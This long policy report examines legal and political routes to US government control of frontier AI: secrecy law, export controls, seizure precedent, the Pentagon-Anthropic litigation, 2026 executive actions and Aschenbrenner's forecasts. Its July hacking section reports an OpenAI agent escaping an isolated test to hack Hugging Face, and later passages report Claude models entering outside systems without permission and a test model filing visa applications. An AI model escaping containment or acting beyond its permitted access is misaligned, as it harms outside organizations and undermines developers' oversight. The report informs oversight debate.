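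The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was much stricter. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel. This information is "born secret", meaning the restrictions apply from the moment anyone thinks of it, even someone with no connection to the government. The Act also gave the government ownership of all fissionable material and nearly all the plants that produced it. In 1954, Congress let companies run licensed reactors but kept the secrecy rules.

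A similar law for AI could give the government control over both the methods and the chips, which is most of what it would need to take the lead. But Congress would have to pass it, and it would be much harder to draft than the 1946 law. Lawmakers then could name bomb design and uranium enrichment, and most of the people who understood them had worked on the government's project. An AI law would have to separate the methods that lead to AGI from the machine learning that universities teach and Chinese labs publish.

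The courts have also never settled whether "born secret" is constitutional. In 1979 the government won an injunction to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information.

### Export controls

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a license to send listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Officials can add an item to the list quickly because Congress exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review.

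Export controls also apply inside American laboratories. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California counts as an export, unless the person is a permanent resident or has certain other protections. If the Commerce Department listed the methods for training frontier models, companies might need licenses to share those methods with many of their own researchers.

In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of the most powerful closed models to the export control list. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, just before companies had to comply. A new rule could give the government considerable control over who uses American AI overseas. But export controls generally don't cover published information, and they don't let officials control what a company trains or sells at home.

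### Seizure and what it would cost

The leading case on seizing companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike, and President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. Two laws allowed presidents to seize property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met them. In 1947, Congress had also considered letting the government seize plants to prevent strikes and decided against it.

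Courts still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown*. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has said nothing, and weakest when he acts against Congress's will. A president who seized OpenAI by decree would probably be in the weakest position, because Congress let the Defense Production Act's requisition power expire the year after the ruling.

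One seizure power from that era survives in the Selective Service Act. The president may take possession of a company's plant if the company refuses a compulsory order for articles or materials that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the armed forces or the nuclear program. The law dates from 1948 and is about factories, so the government would have to convince a court that it covers an AI model. A company could also avoid seizure by filling the order.

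Congress could pass a new law to take control, but the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause would still require "just compensation", which usually means fair market value. The Supreme Court held in 1984 that trade secrets can be property too, so the government could not avoid paying by copying only a company's methods. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion in November. Paying that much would take more than 11 years of spending at the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, not including the cost of new chips.

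The duty to pay compensation would add more to the cost of a seizure than to the time it takes. If Congress has authorized a taking, the government can usually take the property first and argue about the price in court afterward. Temporary possession would cost less than permanent ownership, because the government would pay only for the use of the company.

But owning a company wouldn't let the government force its staff to stay. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor, so researchers could resign after a seizure, and competitors abroad would be glad to hire them. A government with the weights and the data centers could run the current model but might struggle to train the next one without those researchers.

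Regulation avoids most of these problems. Courts rarely require the government to compensate a business when a rule only reduces its value. The company also keeps paying its researchers. A president who could get what he wanted through licenses and inspections would have little reason to spend $1.5 trillion.

### Why control might come by degrees

Some AI policy researchers argued in 2024 that the government would take control of AI through "soft nationalization", using one policy lever after another as national security worries grew. They expected it to buy out the companies only as a last resort.

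They gave three reasons for doubting that the government would nationalize the labs. American policymakers generally believe that private competition produced the country's lead in AI and would fear losing that lead. The labs are closely tied to some of the world's largest companies, whose shareholders would fight a takeover in Congress and the courts. A combination of weaker measures would also satisfy nearly every security concern.

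They listed 13 groups of levers, each running from ordinary regulation to something close to full control:

| Area | A mild lever | A strong lever |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight and management | Officials stationed at the labs | Executives whom the government appoints |
| Projects | One-off contracts | Moving key teams into a federal agency |
| Development | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size |
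| Customers and uses | Reports on major customers | A government agency as the only distributor |
| Compute | Reports on chips and clusters | Federal ownership of the major clusters |
| People and research | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers |
| Security and containment | Outside security audits | A federal off switch for deployed models |
| Ownership and profits | A minority stake or a special tax | Purchase of the whole company |

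Their examples show that they expected the process to stop short of the government buying a frontier developer. In one, foreign governments lure away American researchers in 2027, and the US government restricts where researchers can work and travel. In another, China develops swarms of autonomous drones in 2029, and the US government puts its own directors on the labs' boards and requires permits for advanced chips. In the most extreme example, set in 2035, a small biotech startup finds that its AI can design targeted viruses, and the government buys the company. This is the only example with an outright purchase.

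Soft nationalization could end with the government in the lead. A federal agency that allocated the major clusters, approved each training run and distributed the finished models would control compute and access without owning a share of the companies. If it also decided what the models were trained for, it would meet the full test for taking the lead. But each measure that works gives officials less reason to adopt the next. If inspections and a ban on foreign customers eased their fears, officials could stop there, and the companies would still decide what to train.

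In early 2026, the Pentagon went from a disagreement about contract terms to two of its most drastic legal threats within a few months. This conflicts with another assumption in the account, that officials will start with mild measures and escalate only as needed.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The government also has power as a buyer. An agency can refuse to buy from a company that rejects its terms, even without an emergency or a new law. The company can decline the contract, and normally the government takes no further action.

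Anthropic was a trusted supplier before the dispute, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon had granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

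That fall the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing laws were written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

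Hegseth met Amodei on February 24 and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's business. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

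Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave those that depended on it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The last part of Hegseth's order, read literally, could have cut off Anthropic's compute, because Amazon and Google supply much of it and both are military contractors. The government later conceded in court that no statute allowed this part of the order. A future administration that wants to cut off a developer's access to chips will therefore need a different law, such as the Defense Production Act.

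The Pentagon completed the formal designation on March 3. Emil Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, was also negotiating with Anthropic, and the next day he emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Anthropic sued on March 9. It had to bring two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes, and challenges to designations under one of them go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

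### Two courts, two answers

The early rulings went in opposite directions. On March 26 Judge Rita Lin in California blocked the government's actions while her case continued. On April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation before it. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the danger of managing military AI purchases from a courtroom during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings split too:

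| | California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252, from 2010 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Is hostile intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because of the contract dispute |
| Did Anthropic have a right to respond first? | Yes | No, a chance to respond afterward was enough |
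| Outcome | Designation set aside | Designation upheld, 2–1 |

In California, Judge Lin found that the 2010 law is about covert sabotage and doesn't cover a supplier that argues openly about a contract. She also found that the Pentagon had skipped required steps. The law obliged Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, and nothing in the record showed that he had. Michael's four-page memo was dated March 2, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. Judge Lin concluded that the government wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticizing it.

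The 2018 law is broader because it also covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the majority counted ordinary training as manipulation because Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks. The judges accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on "what Anthropic does, not why" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). They said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the other statute.

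Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should mean something deceptive or subversive, like the words around it. She warned that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced restrictions the government disliked. Her concern is reasonable because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon could label any of these developers a supply chain risk if it showed a national security need and followed the required steps.

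### What the dispute showed about federal power

The dispute gave the government strong power to exclude a developer, but not to control one. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in their defense work. It can't use the D.C. Circuit's ruling to ban Anthropic from the whole government, or to stop contractors from using Claude in their other business. Neither court gave officials any say over what Anthropic trains.

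Exclusion also failed to change Anthropic's terms, at least in public. The company told the California court that the full set of penalties could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but it later completed the largest share sale in history. This only partly tested the government's leverage, because Judge Lin had blocked many of the penalties since March. A developer that depended more on federal money might have given in.

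The government also found it hard to do without the company. In April, Anthropic offered agencies access to Mythos, a new model with advanced hacking abilities. According to news reports in the court record, the National Security Agency and NASA began using it within weeks. Hegseth had told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors, which made his threat credible. It would be much less credible against a company whose model was far ahead of the rest.

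No court ruled on whether Hegseth could use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, because he threatened to use it but did not. His case would have been easier to make for the Claude models the Pentagon already had. Anthropic could not monitor how the military used those models or shut them off, so its two bans were only contract terms, and officials mostly needed a court to set aside such a term. Anthropic could have answered that its usage policy was one of its regular terms of sale, which the Commerce Department's rules protect.

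An order to retrain Claude so that it stopped refusing certain tasks would have been a bigger step. Anthropic could have argued that it did not supply such a model, and that the government was using a law about prioritizing orders to make it design a new product. A government that wanted to direct AGI research through the Act would have to overcome this objection for each new training run, because each would create another product that the company had not chosen to make.

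The dispute also left the constitutional limits on a president mostly untested. Anthropic cited *Youngstown* to argue that Trump had no authority to order every agency to drop its products. Judge Lin rejected this claim because the company had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded his constitutional powers. But telling agencies to stop buying a company's products is very different from seizing the company, so her ruling would be little help to a president who tried to seize one.

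The D.C. Circuit may still reverse its ruling. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the ruling would let any administration punish a company that "falls out of favor" (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court has reversed three major panel rulings that favored the executive since 2018, and Morse expects it to rehear this case too (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). If the ruling stands, a developer that wants military business will have a strong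 reason to accept the Pentagon's terms, even without a threat to use the Defense Production Act.

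## What role does the US government play in frontier AI now?

As of December 2026, the US government pays for AI research, buys frontier models, tests some of them before release and owns shares in dozens of companies. As far as the public record shows, no federal agency directs a frontier developer's training, and most of what the government asks of developers is voluntary.

### What the Genesis Mission builds

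In November 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, a program to speed up scientific research with AI. He compared its urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project. The program began at the Department of Energy. By July 2026, more than 15 agencies had joined and federal commitments exceeded $5 billion, according to the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026). The department had also selected 278 projects to support.

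The Energy Department is building the American Science and Security Platform, which gives researchers shared access to data, computing power and AI tools. Other agencies bring problems and data to it. The health department, for example, will supply records on childhood cancers so Energy Department supercomputers can train models on hundreds of rare subtypes. The Department of Veterans Affairs will combine its health records with veterans' genomes to look for early signs of disease.

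Neither the order nor the July announcement lists AGI as an aim, and $5 billion would fund only a small part of an effort to build it. OpenAI planned to spend that much on compute about every five weeks in 2026. The government is funding the research and building the platform, but the models it is paying for are specialized scientific tools.

The mission could still make a later AGI project easier, because the Energy Department already has secure laboratories and is learning to manage AI work across agencies. But that project would need far more chips, as well as researchers who know how to train frontier models, most of whom work for companies.

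### The military as a customer

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). On June 5 Trump signed a broader directive on military and intelligence use of AI, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum requires agencies to change how they buy AI so they can quickly get the most advanced models from several suppliers. It also allows them to develop AI themselves where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable.

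The directive came three months after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and parts of it address the same problem. Agencies must ensure that companies need the government's approval to switch off, weaken or significantly change a system the military depends on. As far as the law allows, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the directive's policies, although an agency head can grant exceptions of up to a year. This gives the government firm control over the copies it uses, but the developer still decides what to train next and who else may use its systems.

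Some of the directive's other instructions look more like preparation for a government-led project:

- **Secure computing.** Within 90 days, officials had to write a plan for computing that includes high-security facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale".
- **Outside experts.** Within 120 days, they had to start work on a reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help in national security work.
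- **Company security.** By the same deadline, they had to develop partnerships with willing companies, which could include help with vetting staff and protecting data centers.

Secure sites and vetted researchers would each help the government merge the leading developers faster. The company partnerships also have a more ordinary explanation, which is concern about China copying American models. In April the White House had accused China of "industrial-scale" efforts to do this by training on the models' outputs (GovExec, 2026). The directive doesn't specify the size or budget of the computing facilities, or whether they would train models or only run them, and they depend on Congress providing the money.

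The military's new talk of superintelligence is even weaker evidence that the government means to lead. In November the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its head spoke of using "sovereign Super Intelligence" to win military superiority. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that the office's programs did not change. In July the department gave the consulting firm Accenture an $821 million integration job for one of those programs, a data platform. That is about four times the maximum value of the Pentagon's 2025 agreement with Anthropic.

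### How a 90-day review became 30 days

The Trump administration's early AI policy was mostly to remove rules. The administration became more interested in oversight after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and said the model was too dangerous to release to the public. By early May, White House officials were briefing Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on plans for reviewing models. Some officials wanted the government to see new models first but not have the power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

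Trump was due to sign an order on May 21 that would have given the government 90 days for its review, but he called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the investor David Sacks had phoned him to argue that a 90-day review would slow American labs in their competition with China. Trump said only that he disliked "certain aspects" of the order, according to *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026).

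On June 2 he signed a weaker version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Journalists often described this as 30 days before public release, which could come much later. The director of the National Security Agency decides how capable at hacking a model must be to be covered. Officials may also help choose the partners, which gives them a small say over who uses a model first.

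The order rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory license or permit for new models. Vivek Chilukuri of the think tank CNAS (2026) objected that this leaves national security to the "judgment and goodwill of a few companies". The companies have mostly cooperated so far, since the five largest American developers had already agreed to early testing. But the order would not help officials if a company far ahead of the others kept its best model to itself, which is the case that matters most for AGI.

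The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the tasks in President Trump's order resemble those in President Biden's revoked 2023 order. But Trump's order did not restore the requirement to report large training runs. In that respect, formal federal oversight was weaker in June 2026 than in 2024, even though the models were far more capable.

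### The July hacking

In mid-July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models and datasets, disclosed that it had been hacked. An autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack. Hugging Face cofounder Clement Delangue suspected a frontier lab because the agent was so sophisticated.

About a week later OpenAI admitted that its own models were responsible. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, describes how the agent escaped from a security test that OpenAI had isolated from the internet, got online and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The first reports described one agent and one victim, but Townhall later reported that more than a thousand agents and more than one company were involved.

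The incident showed that a frontier model could do harm without anyone telling it to, and that the developer's safeguards could fail. Developers outside the frontier labs might also have been able to cause it. Henrys reports in *Advanced AI models went rogue and hacked startup in 'unprecedented incident'* that Matt Suiche, an engineer at an AI security company, said his firm's agents already got similar results without the latest models. If he is right, government control of the frontier developers would not have removed the danger.

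The White House first responded by monitoring the situation, according to *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026). Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for mandatory safety tests and mandatory disclosure of security incidents. Neither requirement became federal law in the months that followed.

Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta disclosed an incident of its own. The strongest federal response came from the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law. It had opened an investigation over the summer, and in the fall it ordered OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over documents on safety incidents, privacy policies and safeguards, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*.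 Unlike the June order, this one was compulsory. But the commission was looking for possible violations of consumer law, and the investigation gives it no control over what either company trains.

### A "morally binding" accord

On September 29 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, along with OpenAI's president and Elon Musk for xAI, signed an accord with Trump at the White House. They committed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

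1. Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed.

Monitoring during training is the most useful of these steps, because it covers models that a company has not released. But the accord sets no penalties and leaves open who picks the auditors and what standards they apply, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) points out that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised to. The signatories did accept that turning the steps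 into law might eventually make sense.

Rugaber and colleagues report that Trump promised the same day that the government would not limit AI development. He expects AI to matter more than the industrial revolution did. A company, OpenAI, made the most restrictive decision about a frontier model that week when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the meeting.

The accord's timing also suggests a political motive. It came five weeks before the congressional elections, when voters were worried about AI and angry about data centers. In an Associated Press-NORC poll, 64 percent of adults said AI was developing too fast. Trump said that at the same meeting the executives agreed to give more money to schools near their data centers or take steps to reduce energy costs.

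### The Super Intelligence Force

After the meeting, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. On October 4 he created the Super Intelligence Force and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who heads the federal personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff.

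The Super Intelligence Force coordinates federal policy on AI. It has 120 days to study the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what role the government should play, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). It is also supposed to look at how companies report hacks and other incidents, and how the government could respond better with its existing powers. The deadline is February 1, 2027 if counted from October 4, or about two weeks later if counted from when the force began work in mid-October.

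Trump's announcement did not include a budget for the force. Building even a small frontier cluster would cost billions of dollars, so the force could not start an AGI project without a large appropriation or money from other agencies.

**Powers.** The president cannot give a task force legal powers that Congress has not given to him or to its members' agencies. Ferguson's commission can demand documents from companies, and Michael's department can refuse to buy from them. The announcement named no one from the Commerce Department, which runs the main testing center, administers export controls, and writes the rules that let agencies place priority orders with industry. A task force designed to take over the developers would probably have included Commerce from the start.

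The force faced its first test within days. On October 8 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public government website, one in May and 19 in August. The department had not processed any of them, and the model had not broken into its systems. The next day the force announced that AI companies must report and fix such incidents as a national security obligation. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) notes that the statement included no penalties. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the statement's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

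Eight days later, it was unclear whether the obligation existed. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reported that the task force was still considering whether to require reports. Clayton described the government as an overseer, though it did not yet have rules to enforce. He said in an interview that Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that the government should stay informed without "holding people back".

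The Justice Department has since set up its own task force. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), under an October 13 memo the task force coordinates investigations and prosecutions that involve AI and acts as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It will also advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation". Its main targets are spies, criminals and fraudsters who misuse the technology, so it is more likely to protect frontier developers than to control them.

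### Shares in 41 companies

The Cato Institute counted 41 shareholdings by the administration, which had cost about $10 billion by February 2026. Most of that money bought roughly 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. CBS News also lists a stake of about 2 percent in GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, and several deals with mining companies. None of the companies it lists is a frontier AI developer.

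The government's deal with U.S. Steel may be the most relevant one for AGI. It gave the government a "golden share", which allows it to veto some corporate decisions. A golden share in OpenAI that covered model releases would give the government more control than 10 percent of the ordinary stock would.

Talk of the government taking stakes in frontier AI developers began in June, when Trump said his team would "look into" having AI companies give the public an ownership stake, which he called "a partnership with the American public". Senator Bernie Sanders had just proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in stock. In July, OpenAI reportedly offered the government a 5 percent stake. Anthropic and the administration denied discussing a stake in Anthropic.

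Trump told TIME in an interview on September 28 that he would not nationalize the frontier labs. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he replied, "I might. Maybe I could do that" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). In November, he said that the idea of a federal stake in Nvidia had appealed to him, but that he feared legal trouble, such as accusations of insider trading. None of this had led to a purchase by early December.

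Trump mostly talks about these stakes as investments. He told TIME that the Intel shares had made the government about $60 billion. If the government owned part of OpenAI for profit, it would have little reason to interfere with the company's research, and some reason to avoid rules that might lower the share price.

CBS News reports that the White House, which owns no stake in Nvidia, was instrumental in restoring Jensen Huang as the company's chief executive after a series of scandals. Nvidia supplies much of the world's AI computing power, so a chief executive who owed his job to the president might be unusually willing to put a federal project's orders first. No public evidence shows that Huang has done so.

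### What prompted each step

| Step | Level | Binding on developers? | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Funder, and builder of the platform | No | Hopes for faster science and competition with rivals |
| Classified network agreements, May 2026 | Customer | By contract | Demand for the best models |
| Order on model review, June 2 | Overseer | No | Mythos's hacking ability; lobbying then weakened the order |
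| Directive on military use, June 5 | Customer | By contract | Better models and fear of depending on one supplier |
| Federal Trade Commission demands, fall | Overseer | Yes, for documents | Safety incidents and consumer protection |
| White House accord, September 29 | Overseer | No | The hacking, public worry and anger about data centers |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 4 | Overseer | No new powers | The accord needed someone to oversee it |
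| Incident reporting, October 9 | Overseer | Unclear, with no stated penalties | Anthropic's visa applications |
| Stakes in 41 companies, 2025–2026 | Part-owner | Terms vary | Supply chains and financial returns |

Officials began planning the June order because of what Mythos could do, although it had not caused a disaster. Scientific American's *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (2026) credits the model with partly inspiring the order. This supports the claim that better models lead to government involvement.

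Commercial interests and politics largely determined how far the government went. Three phone calls were apparently enough to cut the review period by two-thirds. The July hacking alarmed the public far more than Mythos did, but the White House still took more than two months to respond with a voluntary accord. It responded to the visa applications within a day, perhaps because they involved a federal website, but only with a statement.

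Officials were also responding to particular dangers, mainly hacking, rather than to evidence that AGI was near. The June order is about cybersecurity, and the military directive is about using AI systems in wars and intelligence work. Some lawmakers are thinking about AGI, and an amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would create a Pentagon team to track China's progress toward it. But that proposal is about monitoring a rival. Concern about hacking alone would be unlikely to make the government take the lead in building AGI, because better tests and safeguards could satisfy officials.

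### What the new Congress changes

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on November 3 and take over in January. They will hold at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and 252 of the 435 House seats, with 27 races still uncalled, according to Novak's *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*.

They can investigate without Trump's help. Committee chairs will be able to subpoena officials and companies, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute told CBS News that they are "definitely going to be looking into the equity stakes". They could also demand the government's unpublished framework for testing models. Hearings could teach Congress much more about unreleased models, which would help it recognize sooner that AGI is close.

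Passing laws will be harder. A minority in the Senate can block most bills unless 60 senators vote to proceed, so the Democrats would need up to six Republicans. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need up to 13 Republican senators and 38 Republican representatives. The Democrats will have more leverage over bills that Trump needs, such as the annual spending bills, because they can attach conditions to them.

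A government-led project would need funding on a scale that only Congress can provide. Many Democrats want stricter oversight of AI, and Sanders wants public ownership, but a project that started before 2029 would normally put Trump in charge of AGI. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, has called Trump unserious about AI's risks. Lawmakers who agree might fund inspectors but would be reluctant to fund a frontier cluster under Trump's control. The election therefore makes closer supervision more likely and a government-led project less likely for the next two years, unless an attack or a Chinese breakthrough gets the parties to cooperate.

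### Aschenbrenner's dates so far

Aschenbrenner's forecasts are specific enough to check, and the dates he gave for several of them have arrived. The table lists his forecasts about the US government, along with three about computing and automated research.

| Forecast | State in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| By 2025/26, shocking leaps in capability, and AI that beats PhDs at raw problem-solving | AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics | Right |
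| By 2025/26, AI earns big tech over $100 billion a year | OpenAI and Anthropic together earn at a rate of about $138 billion a year | Right, if those two count as big tech |
| Around 2026, a training cluster with the power of a million H100 chips, using about 1 GW | Colossus 2 has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and 946 MW | Right |
| Around 2026, about $500 billion a year of investment in AI | Four companies plan about $745 billion of capital spending, mostly on AI | Roughly right, perhaps too low |
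| By 2027, models that can do an AI researcher's job are "strikingly plausible" | OpenAI's target is March 2028 | Open, possibly a little early |
| Around 2026/27, a somber mood in Washington, and officials asking whether they need an AGI Manhattan Project | Some officials and lawmakers are alarmed, but the president promises not to limit AI | Partly right so far |
| By 2027/28, training clusters worth $100 billion or more | The largest planned for the end of 2027 would be close | On track |
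| By 2027/28, AI agents widely automate software engineering and office work | Agents do much of the coding at frontier developers but still fail at many longer tasks | On track for software |
| By late 2026, 2027 or 2028, a government AGI project, with its core team at a secure site | No sign of one | Open until the end of 2028 |
| By 2028/29, an intelligence explosion | AI speeds up research, but people still supply most of the central ideas | Open |
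| By 2030, superintelligence | Not yet | Open |

The revenue figure adds Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, to the annual rate of almost $70 billion that NDTV Profit reports for OpenAI. The $100 billion cluster estimate starts from Berg and Ho's figures, which imply that one H100-equivalent of hardware cost about $45,000 in 2025. If each dollar buys 30 percent more computing every year, as they assume, that will fall to about $27,000 in 2027. The largest site Epoch AI expects by the end of that year, with 3.5 million H100-equivalents, would then cost about $94 billion.

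Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and money have been very accurate, though many readers in 2024 considered them his wildest claims. The government has moved more slowly than he forecast. It is too early to call his forecasts about it wrong, but the delay is informative because the evidence he expected to push Washington into action arrived roughly when he said it would. If no government project exists at the end of 2028, slow technical progress will not be a good explanation.

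The rest of that window falls within Trump's term, which ends in January 2029, so the forecast probably depends on a president who has rejected nationalization and opposes limits on AI. Aschenbrenner expected something more like a joint venture than a seizure, and Trump has not ruled out a joint venture. He also likes deals that give the government a share of the profits, so he might agree to one if the companies asked for federal help with power, chips or security.

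Other forecasts are less dramatic. The IAPS workshop put the chance that the government would nationalize a company midway through developing AGI at only 4 percent, part of the 34 percent it gave to government-led projects of every kind. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, draws on about 25 tabletop exercises in which players took the roles of governments and companies. Like Aschenbrenner, it assumes very fast progress, but in its scenario the Pentagon is only buying more from the leading developer in late 2026, which is close to what happened.

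In the scenario, Chinese spies steal the company's best model in early 2027. The president considers nationalizing the company, but his advisers and technology executives talk him out of it, and he adds military and intelligence staff to its security team instead. That October, after a leak alarms the public, officials join the company's leaders on a committee that oversees the work. By then the government would have a say in what the company trained, without having bought a share, but most of the research would already be done.

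## What are the arguments for and against a government-led project?

Aschenbrenner and others want the government in charge partly because they expect foreign spies to steal AI models. They argue that a company that builds AGI without military-grade protection will in effect build it for China too. Opponents reply that a national project could provoke an attack, put too much power in one place, or fail. Any of these arguments, even a wrong one, could change how likely a government-led project is by persuading officials or voters.

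### Can companies keep their models from spies?

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. It describes a year of research in which Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists and toured a data center with former special forces soldiers. Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI's security risks, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*.

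According to a former OpenAI researcher, two flaws in the company's systems went unfixed for months. One could give access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. Physical security was also weak. Soldiers worked out how an attack costing at most $30,000 could shut down a $2 billion data center for at least six months, though a cheap addition to the building would block the simplest versions of the attack.

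Outsiders can't check most of this because the sources are anonymous and the brothers blacked out many details. Their firm also gives security advice, so it has a reason to find problems. But their explanation for weak security is plausible even if the details are wrong. Protecting a model properly means isolating its network, inspecting devices and vetting staff. These measures slow research, so a company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors.

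The usual reply is that the government can help with security without deciding what anyone trains. A rule that applied to every American developer would remove most of the competitive disadvantage of obeying it. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the nonprofit Forethought, argues that the government could provide or require strong security for several companies at once. A single project would have fewer systems to defend and more money to defend them, but rivals would attack it earlier and try harder. Yusuf Mahmood, testifying to a House committee in April 2026 about Chinese theft of American AI, recommended expert government offices devoted to AI. Even Harris and Harris want the National Security Agency to work with every frontier developer now, whether or not a national project follows.

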